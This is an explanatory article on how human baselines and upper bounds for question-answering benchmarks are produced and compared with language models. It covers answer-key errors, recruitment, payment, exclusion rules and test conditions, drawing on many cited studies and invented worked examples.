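# Human baselines and upper bounds for question-answering benchmarks

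## What a human score on a benchmark is and how it is made

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to test language models. An item is one question together with its answer key, which is the answer or answers that the benchmark counts as correct. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of items that a model answers correctly. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, compare this to a trivia tournament, where someone writes the questions, keeps them secret until the day, collects everybody's answers and declares a winner. People can also answer the benchmark's questions, and their score is the basis for claims about how a model compares with people.

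Benchmark items are either multiple-choice or free-answer. Grading a multiple-choice item takes no judgment, but blind guessing scores 50% on average with two options and 20% with five. A free-answer item has no options, so the answerer has to produce the answer. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind, built from Dutch word puzzles that each give three clues to a single word. For example, the clues might be a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, the name of the drink and the Dutch word for lawyer. Guessing scores almost nothing on such items, but someone has to decide which answers count as the same. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger describe an item from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* about a newspaper writer whose name at the time was Samuel Clemens. The answer key lists only his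 later pen name, Mark Twain, so most automatic grading would mark "Samuel Clemens" wrong.

Question format affects people's scores as well as models'. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions about images, first with every item cut to two options, then with the original, longer lists restored for some items. Human accuracy on those items fell by 16 to 21 points.

### Why 82% means little by itself

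Whether a model's score of 82% is good or poor depends partly on how well people do on the same task. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a collection of English language-understanding tasks, includes WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two alternatives. People score 80% on WiC and 100% on COPA, so a model that scored 82% on both would be 2 points ahead of people on WiC and 18 points behind them on COPA.

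Errors in the answer key can also lower the highest score that a correct reader can get. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found several such errors in SuperGLUE. One item has a passage explaining that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the key says "true", so anyone who understands the passage is marked wrong. If 18% of a benchmark's items were like this one, a flawless reader would score 82%, and a model with that score might already be answering every item correctly.

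A model's score needs to be compared with a human baseline and an upper bound. The human baseline is the score of a typical individual from a stated population under stated conditions. The upper bound, or ceiling, is an estimate of the highest attainable score, based on either the combined answers of several people or the share of items with a correct answer key. The gap between a model's score and the upper bound is called the model's headroom.

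### Three quantities under one name

In practice, publications use "human performance" and "ceiling" loosely, for at least three different things.

One kind of human score is that of a typical individual. Nine native Dutch speakers tried van Noord and Voors's 200 test puzzles. Two of them answered the whole set and scored 49.5% and 61.0%. The other seven split the set between them and got 51.5% of it right. The mean of the three scores is 54.0%.

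A human score can also be that of the best person or of several people combined. At least one of the three attempts was right for 157 of the 200 Dutch puzzles, which gives a combined score of 78.5%, far above any single person's score. On most SuperGLUE tasks, five paid and trained workers labelled each item, and the majority answer counted. *MANBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions about text and images, reports a "best human" score of 90.48%, well above the participants' average. A 21-year-old student with a background in algorithm competitions achieved it.

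The remaining quantity is the score a perfect answerer would get given the faults in the answer key, which doesn't depend on human ability. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026 it released a corrected version, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If every one of those errors had made the key's answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that after the correction, models all scored higher but ranked much as before, and the best reached 87% on the main set of problems.

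The combined score of a few people can be well below that of a perfect answerer. On the Dutch puzzles, the combined human score was 78.5%, the share of puzzles solved in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% overall and 72.5% on the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had failed to solve.

*See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024) gives three estimates of human performance on a single benchmark, all from paid undergraduates. Untrained students scored 81.0% by majority vote on 20 items. Trained students averaged 90.2% on 100 items, or 92.5% excluding one who had failed the qualifying test. In the first round of formal labelling, the students' labels matched the final key 96.7% of the time. This last figure overstates their accuracy, because the final key is a checked and revised version of those same labels. A model that scored 88% would be above the first estimate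 and below the other two.

### Ten items and three people

This invented example shows the arithmetic. Anna, Ben and Carla each answer ten free-answer items. A tick means the answer agrees with the key.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 80% |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | 50% |
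| Carla | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | 50% |

Item 10 asks for the capital of Australia. All three wrote "Canberra", but the key, by mistake, says "Sydney". The other nine keys are sound. Here is what the same thirty answers yield, before and after someone corrects item 10:

| Way of counting | Key as written | Key corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the three people | 50% | 60% |
| Mean of the three people | 60% | 70% |
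| Majority vote | 70% | 80% |
| Best person | 80% | 90% |
| At least one person right | 90% | 100% |
| Perfect answerer | 90% | 100% |

With the key as written, the baseline is 50% or 60%, depending on whether "typical" means the median or the mean, and the upper bound is anywhere from 70% to 90%. A model that scores 70% is above the typical person, level with the majority vote and below Anna. Correcting the key for one question raises every human figure by ten points. The model's score rises only if it also answered "Canberra", and falls to 60% if it answered "Sydney".

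Epoch AI set eight teams of strong mathematicians against o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, on 23 FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the problems and the model 22%, while 35% were solved by at least one team. Epoch AI thought 19% was a little too low as a human score, because no team had experts in every field, and 35% too high, because it gave people eight attempts at each problem and the model one.

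### The procedure, step by step

The invented example varied only the answer key and the way answers were counted. In a real study, researchers make choices well before those steps, and each choice can change the result.

1. Choose a population. Van Noord and Voors used volunteers, people who take part by choice and without payment, and found them through their own personal network. Epoch AI wanted exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, and paid them. This choice settles whose score the baseline is.
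2. Choose the items. People seldom have time for a whole benchmark. On BoolQ, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, the human score rests on 100 items, about 3% of the number that models answer. Epoch AI picked problems to suit its participants' knowledge, and the selection leaned towards the hardest tier. When it reweighted the results to match the full benchmark, the team average rose from 19% to about 30%, though Epoch AI itself doubts that the adjustment is any good.
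3. Set the conditions, which means time, tools, instructions and practice. The Dutch volunteers had no time limit and no outside help. Epoch AI's teams had four and a half hours and the internet.
4. Collect the answers. The designer decides how many people attempt each item, and what to do about those who skip items or don't try. The better of the two Dutch volunteers who took the full test left 47 puzzles blank, and each blank counted as an error.
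5. Grade them. The choice here is how far an answer may depart from the key. Van Noord and Voors ignored capital letters and stray spaces and otherwise demanded an identical word. They then read through a large sample of the wrong answers by hand, found seven puzzles with a second acceptable answer, and rescored everything.
6. Aggregate the graded answers into one figure. The table above lists some of the ways, and there are others. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) takes the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem and calls the result "human", on the grounds that many of its 517 online participants made little effort.
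7. Test the human figure against the models'. What matters here is how large a difference the study could detect. With 23 problems, a single problem is worth more than four points, so Epoch AI was right to call 22% and 19% roughly on par.

A reader who has only the final percentage cannot undo any of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, therefore requires a report to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions and any important differences from the test the model took. Declerck and colleagues go further and propose that benchmark designers publish every individual answer, so that others can recalculate the human score differently. But about half of the 101 visual benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues audited give no human baseline.

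### What a human score is for

Benchmark designers collect human scores for three purposes, and a study that serves one of them well may be useless for another.

The most modest purpose of a human score is to show that the items make sense and have answers a person can find. A few capable people working under generous conditions are enough for this, and it hardly matters whether they are typical. *StateSight* (2026), a benchmark of spatial puzzles for models that read images, gave 60 items to thirty adults with no time limit. It describes them as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, and uses their scores to check that people can interpret the tasks, not to make claims about the general population. Later readers may mistake such a score for a baseline. The published human accuracy on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues'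 own participants, who saw 96 of the items on a screen of fixed size and could not zoom in, reached no more than 60.6%. Both figures may well be accurate. Kang and colleagues think the published one was meant only to show that people could do the task.

Measuring headroom requires an upper bound, and a typical person's score is of little help. Once GPT-5.6 Sol had passed the Dutch volunteers' 54%, that score could no longer indicate how much room for improvement remained. A designer who wants to measure headroom is better off collecting many answers to each item or paying experts to check the answer keys.

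The most demanding use of a human score is to support a claim that a model matches or exceeds people. The score must come from the population named in the claim, with enough people and items to rule out luck, and people and model must get the same items and grading. People must also get credit for being right, which is hard to ensure when the answer key consists of other people's answers. In *TyDi QA*, a benchmark in eleven languages, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) considered what they call a fair contest, in which every correct answer would count, but they could not afford the very large pool of people it would have required in each language. They instead graded one person's answer against the answers of two others, and called the result a "lesser estimate of human performance", since two people who disagree may both be right. On the task of finding a short answer in an article, this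 put human performance at 70.1 out of 100. A model could score higher than that and still give fewer correct answers than the people did.

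## Recruiting the participants and giving them questions

Clark and colleagues could not afford the pool of participants they wanted, and few benchmark designers can. Most test whoever is available and willing, then have to work out which population the score represents. How they recruit participants and which items they give each person can each change the human score by many points.

### People close at hand

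Many designers start with students or colleagues. For *CaTS-Bench*, a benchmark about time series (sequences of measurements, such as monthly sales), Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) invited university students through academic networks. The students received no pay, used no outside tools and could stop whenever they liked. Each form had 10 to 14 multiple-choice questions and took three to six minutes. When the students had to pick the line plot that matched a series and its description, they scored 95%, and no model scored above 34%. University students probably read charts better than the general public does, but the gap of at least 61 points is so large that the general public would probably still have beaten the models. On questions about which of two series varies more, the students scored 90% and Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 85%, so a less practised group might well have scored lower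 than Gemini.

Zhang, Lu and Jaitly (2023), in *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games*, recruited 108 unpaid volunteers from their company, Apple. In each game, a volunteer tried to identify a hidden thing or celebrity by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions of a language model that knew the answer. The volunteers played a little over 200 games in 30 days, or about two each. They identified 24% of the things and 31% of the celebrities, while OpenAI's GPT-4 identified 49% and 59%. People at a technology company are unlikely to be worse at this than the public, so GPT-4's lead would probably hold against the public too. If the volunteers had won, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because they probably play better than the public.

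A 2026 study also drew on its authors' own networks for participants. It examined time horizons (the length of task that a model can complete) for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, and it collected 733 human attempts. Its 31 participation records do not show how many different people took part, which is one of the first things *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires a human baseline to report. The number matters because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other, so 700 attempts by 20 people provide much less information about people in general than 700 attempts by 700 people.

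Local recruiting can also produce the wrong population. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tests whether people and models can tell if "they" refers to one person or several. The study first recruited local students who had done well in linguistics classes, partly to avoid the ethical concerns about crowdsourced labour. Nearly all of those available spoke English as a second language, a problem for a test of intuitions about English. The study then used Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, to add 41 native speakers who described themselves as linguists and 25 who were not linguists. It kept the groups separate instead of pooling their scores, so readers can see what native fluency and training each contribute.

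### Specialists

A benchmark about a profession needs people from that profession, and such volunteers are scarce. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, tested 19 volunteers on part of ChemBench, a chemistry benchmark. The methods section does not explain how they found the volunteers. Of the 16 who reported their experience, 13 were doctoral students with a master's degree, two were beyond their first postdoctoral job, and one had a bachelor's degree. On some questions the volunteers could use tools such as web search and chemical drawing software, but not language models or other people's help. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, still scored almost twice as high as the best volunteer.

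That result is weaker evidence about specialists than it seems, because the test covered the whole of chemistry and nobody specializes in all of it. On questions from a certification exam under Germany's Chemical Prohibition Ordinance, the chemists scored 3% and GPT-4 scored 71%. Most doctoral students have little reason to learn those regulations, and a safety officer would presumably have done far better.

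*SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark about predicting the results of scientific experiments, avoids this problem by giving each expert questions from their own field. These experts were separate from the ones who had helped to build the benchmark, and about three quarters of them had doctorates. ChemBench compares a model with one chemist who has to answer everything, while *SciPredict* compares it with a suitable expert for each question, so a model can easily beat the first baseline and lose to the second.

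### The public online

Designers who want many participants can open a test to anyone. LabintheWild is a website for experiments with unpaid participants. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) explains that people take part to see their own results and compare themselves with others. Some of the site's experiments have attracted tens of thousands of people, but researchers have little control over how fast they arrive. The 2022 study therefore added paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

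*Imagine a dragon made of seaweed* (2024), a study of whether pictures help people learn from Wikipedia articles, also used both kinds of participant, with 445 from LabintheWild and 303 from Prolific. They were aged 10 to 89 and came from 53 countries, a wider range than a university department could offer. But more than a third reported education at graduate level or above, which suggests that people who choose to take a public test are still not typical of the public.

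Advertising makes the selection stronger. In *Quizz*, Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich (2014) used online adverts to find unpaid players for multiple-choice quizzes. They ran two campaigns with the same advert and budget. In one, they targeted people interested in the quiz's topic and told the advertising system how useful each visitor's answers had been. This campaign produced 2,866 answers, compared with 279 from the untargeted one, and the answers were also better. For medical quizzes, the system learned to place the adverts on health sites such as the Mayo Clinic's. This suited Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich, who wanted to collect correct facts, but it would be a serious fault in a baseline study because the advertising system would be choosing participants for their high scores.

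### Who stays to the end

Many volunteers drop out. In *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) measured how predictable written Ukrainian is by asking people to repeatedly guess the next letter of a sentence. They recruited mainly through the messaging service Telegram and by word of mouth. Of 323 people who began to register, 256 confirmed that they would take part, 184 started a session and 131 completed two or more. The researchers had already made the task more bearable by showing the first 70 letters of each sentence.

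Drop-out skews the average score because people don't leave at random. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich found that players who knew the topic kept answering, while players who got questions wrong tended to give up. An average over all answers therefore gives more weight to the better players. Suppose one volunteer answers 100 items and gets 80% right, and another answers ten, gets 30% right and quits. The average over answers is about 75%, but the average over the two people is 55%.

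Designers can shorten the test, as Zhou and colleagues did, or give people a reason to continue. Lavreniuk and colleagues held a prize draw in which each completed session improved a person's chances, which rewarded quantity rather than accuracy. Zhang and colleagues put up a leaderboard that showed the volunteers' results next to the models'. The evidence that such feedback keeps people answering is mixed. In controlled tests on *Quizz*, players gave about 15% more answers when they saw the correct answer after each question. When they saw their rank by percentage correct, they gave about 7% fewer answers and 10% fewer correct ones, perhaps because low ranks discouraged people. Showing the correct answers is also risky in a baseline study, since players can pass them on.

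### Does payment buy effort?

Research doesn't clearly show that paid participants try harder than volunteers. *Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation* (2020) reviews earlier studies and reports that volunteers' answers are often as reliable as paid workers', though volunteers take longer and more often fail to finish. *Imagine a dragon made of seaweed* cites work in which LabintheWild's volunteers were more attentive and scored higher than paid participants. But its own study excluded 13 of the 445 volunteers for finishing in less than a minute, compared with one of the 303 paid participants.

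Lavreniuk and colleagues assume that volunteers are less engaged than paid workers. Their volunteers contributed an average of 93 correctly guessed letters each, compared with 253 for paid workers in an earlier English version of the experiment. But the two experiments differed in more than pay, and contributing fewer letters doesn't mean the volunteers guessed less accurately. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich got better answers from unpaid players than from paid workers, at the same cost or less. These findings would fit together if volunteers vary in quality at the start but those who stay to the end are good. Volunteers with no interest in a quiz can close the page, whereas paid workers have to reach the last question to collect their money.

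The amount of pay seems to have little effect on the quality of participants' work. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) reviews studies of this question and reports that most found no link, although a few found that higher pay helped. In one of the studies, low pay slowed recruitment without affecting quality.

A proofreading experiment in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) gave a more encouraging result. Workers found more errors when they could earn a bonus for good work, but also when everyone got the bonus regardless. The paper suggests that workers always believe their pay depends on satisfying the client, so they work harder when more money is at stake. The bonus for good work cost less, at an average of $0.97 per worker against $1.50. However, proofreading is a favourable case because anyone who looks for longer will find more mistakes.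 A bonus can't help people recall facts they never knew, and it should help most on items that need patience, such as long puzzles or passages that people are tempted to skim.

Payment makes long tests possible. For *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) wanted up to five hours from each person, to compare people with models on tasks such as judging what one does and doesn't know. They paid 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 engineers $70 each. The engineers averaged 66.7 out of 100, the doctoral students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. The choice of population changed the human average by at most four points, while the models' scores ranged over more than 24.

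### Consent and ethics review

Studies of this kind carry little risk, but researchers still need participants' informed consent, and universities usually require an ethics committee to review the plan first. Li and colleagues obtained approval from such a committee, written consent from every participant, and a parent's permission for the high-school students. Mirza and colleagues consulted their university's ethics commission, which judged the study safe.

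The wording of the consent form limits what designers can do later. Zhou and colleagues' form states that participation is voluntary and anonymous, that people may withdraw without consequences, and that only aggregated results will be published. These promises are sensible, but the last one rules out publishing every individual answer, which Declerck and colleagues recommend. Designers who plan to do so have to ask for permission at the start. Full anonymity also makes it impossible to tell whether two forms came from the same person. Giving each participant a random code solves this without recording names.

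### Practice items and attention checks

People do badly on the first few items of an unfamiliar task while they work out what to do. Practice items reduce the problem but may not remove it. In *Imagine a dragon made of seaweed*, every participant had a practice round before reading three articles. The researchers nevertheless discarded all answers about the first article, because people were still getting used to the procedure. This departed from their preregistered plan, so they also published the results with those answers included.

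Zhang and colleagues gave players a tutorial and, as optional training, let them see which question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, would have asked at the previous step. This training is questionable for a human baseline because players who used it were learning from one of the models in the comparison.

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads the instructions will get right. Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, put two in a survey for 40 Prolific workers, who had to combine facts from several paragraphs. All 40 passed. Researchers can also screen participants by response time. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) compares models with 480 native speakers, 40 for each language. The researchers excluded 39 people who had left answers out, failed attention checks or taken less than a second or more than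 a minute to respond, and recruited replacements to keep the groups equal. The one-minute limit is open to question, since a person who takes longer may be thinking hard.

Researchers can also ask participants whether they cheated. In *Imagine a dragon made of seaweed*, the last question was whether the participant had cheated or had technical trouble. In a preliminary test, four of 51 paid participants said the researchers should not use their answers, for reasons such as cheating.

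Designers should set their rules for excluding participants before they see any scores. Otherwise they can try several and keep the one that gives the result they like. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) asked 200 people to judge chatbot responses, and announced in advance that it would exclude anyone who finished in less than four minutes or failed a quality check at the end. Nobody was that fast, and four people failed the check.

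### How removing low scorers raises the baseline

The rules so far concern behaviour, but some designers also remove people because of their scores. This is riskier, since the score is what they are trying to measure. Su and colleagues excluded one of their 40 workers, whose overall score was more than two standard deviations below the mean. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people fall that far below the mean, so a group of 40 will contain about one such person even when everybody tries their best. Nobody removes the person who scores equally far above the mean, so these exclusions can only raise the average.

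This rule has a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, it raises the mean by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is less than one point if the standard deviation is 15 points. It has no effect in a study with five or fewer participants, because none of them can be more than two standard deviations from the mean. Su and colleagues also had a better reason to exclude the person, whose answers made no sense.

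Harsher rules for excluding sessions can produce almost any human score. Lavreniuk and colleagues reported how the score changed when they removed different shares of the worst sessions. They measured performance in bits per character, where lower is better and someone who always guessed the next letter on the first attempt would score zero.

| Worst sessions removed | Sessions left | Human score (bits per character) |
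|---|---|---|
| None | 663 | 1.830 |
| 10% | 597 | 1.756 |
| 50% | 332 | 1.382 |
| 65% | 233 | 1.201 |
| 80% | 133 | 0.896 |
| 90% | 67 | 0.327 |

The best language models scored about 0.7 on the same articles. They do much better than people in every row except the last, where people are twice as good as the models. Part of that jump must be luck, because keeping only the best tenth of sessions also selects the luckiest ones. Some participants also reported that they could look up the sentences online, which may explain more of the jump.

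Lavreniuk and colleagues removed 65%. This was defensible because they wanted to know how predictable Ukrainian is, and a bored guesser makes the language look less predictable than it is. But their figure of 1.201 would be badly misleading as the score of a typical person.

Zhang and colleagues also removed games, but only after reading them. They dropped unfinished games, irrelevant chat and nonsensical repetition, and kept 201 games, or 93%. Some of the unfinished games may have belonged to players who were stuck, so removing them could also have inflated the human success rate. The effect must be small, because even if every dropped game was a loss, keeping them all would have lowered the success rate on things from 24% to about 22%.

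A test for guessing is safer than a cut-off based on other people's scores, because a weak but honest participant can pass it. Li and colleagues compared each person's accuracy with what random guessing would give, using

z = (p − g) / √(g(1 − g) / n)

where p is the person's accuracy, g the accuracy expected from guessing and n the number of questions. On 100 questions with four options, someone who guesses throughout will score about 25%, which makes z roughly 0. Someone who scores 70% has a z above 10. The people to worry about are therefore those with a z close to zero. Li and colleagues describe the opposite rule, under which they reviewed answer sheets by hand if z was far from zero in either direction. Taken literally, that would flag all the good participants and miss the guessers. They also checked for implausibly fast answers, and in the end they replaced five people, three of them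 high-school students.

### Deciding who answers what

The simplest plan is to have every participant answer every question. Mirza and colleagues' volunteers answered all 236 questions in random order, without skipping any. Because everyone answers the same questions, differences in scores reflect the people and not the questions. The drawback is that a long test tires participants, and tired participants do worse. Li and colleagues' 153 items took five hours, with advice to take a break every 60 to 90 minutes.

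A designer can instead give each person a few randomly chosen items. This is easy to program but leaves the number of answers per question to chance. In *Imagine a dragon made of seaweed*, each participant saw three of 94 articles. Some questions received 74 answers and others only two, and about a hundred of the 470 questions received none. A percentage based on two answers is almost useless, even if the average across all questions looks reasonable.

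Balanced forms fix this by giving every item the same number of answers. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), 300 medical students shared a test of 1,737 questions, and every question received exactly six answers. The human score therefore covers the whole test, although no student came close to taking all of it. The students gave 10,422 answers in total, or about 35 each on average.

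The arithmetic for planning such a study is short. The number of people needed is the number of items, times the answers wanted for each, divided by the items per person. For 200 items with five answers each and 20 items per person, that makes 50 people. To build the forms, the designer:

1. shuffles the 200 items and cuts them into ten forms of 20;
2. gives each form to a different person;
3. shuffles again and repeats, until there have been five rounds.

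Reshuffling the items matters because if the same 20 always stayed together, five weak participants could make an ordinary form look hard. When a volunteer drops out, the designer gives that form to somebody new. A simpler method for a public game is to offer players the items with the fewest completed games so far, as Zhang and colleagues did. Every item in their game ended up with at least two completed games.

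### The same items for people and models

If people answer only part of a benchmark, the models' scores must come from that same part, even if the models already have scores on the full benchmark. Zhang and colleagues' volunteers played with 30 celebrities and identified 31%. GPT-3.5 had identified 27% in the main evaluation, which would put people four points ahead. But the volunteers had been given easier celebrities. On the same 30, GPT-3.5 identified 41%, ten points more than the volunteers.

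The same can happen with a much smaller shift. The best model scored 66.1 on the whole of AwarenessBench, just below the engineers' 66.7, but the best model scored 66.8 on the items that people answered. Neither gap is large enough to mean anything, but comparing scores from different sets of items would have reversed the ranking.

Even when people and models answer the same questions, the comparison can favor people if the designer chose questions that are hard for models. Zhou and colleagues started with about 4,000 questions of each type and removed those that one model, Qwen 2.5 Omni, had answered correctly. This made the test more demanding, but no one removed the questions that people did well on, so the human lead is likely to be larger on the remaining questions than on the original set.

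When a benchmark is too long for people to complete, designers usually give them a stratified subset. They sort the items into groups, such as by topic and difficulty, and draw some at random from each. Suppose that half of a benchmark is easy, 30% is medium and 20% is hard, and that people score 90%, 70% and 40% on the three groups. A subset with the same proportions will give a human score of about 74%. A subset with equal numbers from each group would give about 67%, and the designer would need to weight each group's score by its share of the full benchmark to get 74%.

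Mirza and colleagues deliberately chose questions in different proportions from the full benchmark. They took all the questions marked as advanced, up to three from each combination of topic and skill, and none about chemical intuition. The comparison between people and models is fair because both were scored on the same 236 questions, but the chemists' score does not estimate how they would do on all 2,788.

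Li and colleagues had to cut 14,381 items down to 153. They sorted the items for each task by difficulty, split them into three to ten bands and drew from every band. Among the subsets that met their requirements, they chose the one on which models' scores best matched their scores on the full benchmark, with a correlation of 0.87. They defined difficulty by how badly models did, which is a weakness because an item that most models get wrong may be easy for people. A subset that is balanced for models can therefore still be too easy or too hard for humans. Testing a larger set of items on a few people first would show whether this is a problem.

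Li and colleagues ran a trial with three people. All three got every question right on two of the tasks, so Li and colleagues left those tasks out of the human test and entered 100% as the human score. They also dropped two self-awareness tasks that made no sense for people. That left two tasks for the human self-awareness score, one of which is an assumed 100%. The lowest-scoring human group was about 50% ahead of the median model on self-awareness, and a good part of that lead may come from the assumed score rather than from the 36 participants' answers.

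## Time limits, internet access and other test conditions

The same people can get very different scores on the same items under different rules. A designer must decide how long participants get, what they may look up, whether they see the question before the material, and what happens when they leave an answer blank. Most of these rules have a counterpart for models, such as a cap on output length, and a comparison is fair only if the human and model conditions roughly match.

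### Four ways of looking at the same picture

HumanVQA, which Kang and colleagues released in November 2026, measures how much test conditions affect human scores. It contains 960 two-option items about images, 96 from each of ten sets of benchmark questions. The 153 paid participants gave 35,136 answers. One hundred of them took part online and 20 in person, and another 33 answered some of the items online with the original, longer lists of options.

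The image stayed on the screen either for 80 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to move around it, or until the participant chose to continue. The question appeared either only after the image or both before and after it. Every participant worked under all four combinations. The table shows the accuracy of the 100 online participants and how many of the 20 models scored higher.

| Condition | Image shown | Question first shown | Human accuracy | Models above people |
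|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | after image | 66.9% | 13 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | before image | 68.7% | 13 |
| Free viewing | no limit | after image | 75.8% | 7 |
| Guided search | no limit | before image | 81.0% | 6 |

Viewing time affected accuracy more than question order did. When the question came last, unlimited viewing raised accuracy by 8.8 points over an 80-millisecond glimpse. Showing the question first added another 5.2 points with unlimited viewing but only 1.8 with the glimpse, because people had too little time to look for what the question asked about. Overall, accuracy was 14 points higher under guided search than after a glimpse, and the gap ranged from 6.7 points on one set of questions to 24.4 on another. On one item, all five people answered correctly under guided search, compared with one of six after a glimpse.

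Seven of the 20 models therefore did better than people under some test conditions and worse under others. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 72.4%, which is 5.5 points ahead of people who glimpsed the images and 8.6 points behind people who searched them. The choice of conditions matters most when people and models have similar scores. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 93.5% and was ahead of people in every condition.

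Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard condition because it is closest to how researchers usually test models. A language model that can read images receives the image and the question together, although some older systems convert the image into numbers before using the question, which is more like free viewing. Viewing time is harder to match. A model's closest equivalent to time for thought is room to write out its reasoning, and the OpenAI models in this study could produce at most ten tokens (words or parts of words). People under guided search could think for as long as they liked, so the comparison may have slightly favored them.

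Readers of most benchmark reports cannot tell which of the four conditions a human score came from. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports, using GPT-4o to find the relevant passages and then checking every entry by hand. They found no human baseline in 52, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one report stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Human scores were above 70% in 40 of the 47 reports that gave a number. The audit acknowledges that the original studies may have been careful, but readers cannot reconstruct what the participants did from the reports.

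### Published scores that did not reproduce

Three of the benchmarks in HumanVQA have a single published human score. On Winoground, which asks people to match captions to pictures, participants scored 87.5% under guided search, close to the published 89.5%. Participants did not reproduce the other two scores. Even under guided search, they scored 38 points below the published score on V\* and 13 points below the published 95.7% on MMVP.

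Kang and colleagues call these comparisons approximate. The published scores cover each full benchmark in its original format, while their own scores cover 96 items with two options each. They add that their results do not diminish the original work, which had a more modest aim.

The differences in format make the gaps harder to explain, though, because they should have helped the new participants. Cutting V\*'s items to two options made guessing easier, and MMVP's published score counts a person as right only if they answer both questions in a pair correctly. The screen is a more likely cause, at least for V\*, because people could not zoom in and the details in its images may have been too small to see at any of the three sizes used. They scored 48% on V\* after a glimpse, no better than guessing.

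For a model, the matching condition is the resolution of the image it receives. When the researchers cut the tokens representing an image from 1,280 to 16 in Qwen2.5-7B, the model's accuracy fell from 88% to 76%. A designer who gives the model the full image should let people zoom in or else label the human score as limited by the display.

### Time limits for each item

A longer time limit raises scores only if people can use the extra time well. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer two-option questions about stories of around 5,000 words. They kept the limit short to test whether written arguments for each option would help people who had not read the story. The pilot began with a limit of 60 seconds, and the researchers tried 90 and then 120 after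 some workers said they needed more time. Accuracy barely changed, and if anything it was slightly lower with 120 seconds than with 90.

This is poor evidence that time doesn't matter. At an ordinary reading speed, 5,000 words take about 20 minutes, so all three limits allowed people only to skim or search for a phrase. Parrish and colleagues point out that even two minutes may have been too short. In the main experiment, which had a 90-second limit, most workers answered before the time was up, and workers who took longer on average were no more accurate. But accuracy could be flat between one and two minutes and still be much higher at twenty.

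The experiment also included catch trials, which can be used to check that a time limit is workable. These made up about one task in ten and looked like the others, but anyone making an effort could find the answer in time. The median worker got 88.9% of them right, so the limit left time to use the page and give an answer.

A time limit on the whole session affects who ends up in the baseline. Kang and colleagues gave online participants 140 minutes and rejected 33 people, about a fifth of those who started, for not finishing in time. Rejecting them lowered the human score if they were slow because they were careful, but raised it if they were distracted. Researchers who use such a rule could show which happened by publishing the scores of the people they rejected.

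A model's speed depends on the hardware, so designers limit its tokens, steps or searches instead of its time. These limits can't be converted into minutes of human work, so it is best to state both the human and the model limits and to test whether raising either one changes the result.

### Thirty minutes or two hours of searching

Time limits have the largest effect on questions that take hours to answer. *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 questions that require searching Korean websites. One asks for the title of the thirteenth poem in a poet's tenth collection, and the solver first has to identify the poet from a question in a 2018 mock exam. For the human baseline, four native Korean speakers split 60 of the questions, with one person making a single attempt at each. They had 30 minutes per question and could use any search engine but no language model.

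They answered 9 of the 60 questions correctly (15%) and 7 incorrectly, and left 44 unanswered. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 26 of the same questions correctly (43%).

The human score of 15% measures what one person can find in half an hour. All 44 unanswered attempts ran to the full 30 minutes, for a total of 22 hours of work. With more time, the score could have been anywhere from 15%, if none of those searches had succeeded, to 88%, if all of them had. Lee and colleagues say that their figures do not measure the performance of people with unlimited time, collaborators or specialized tools.

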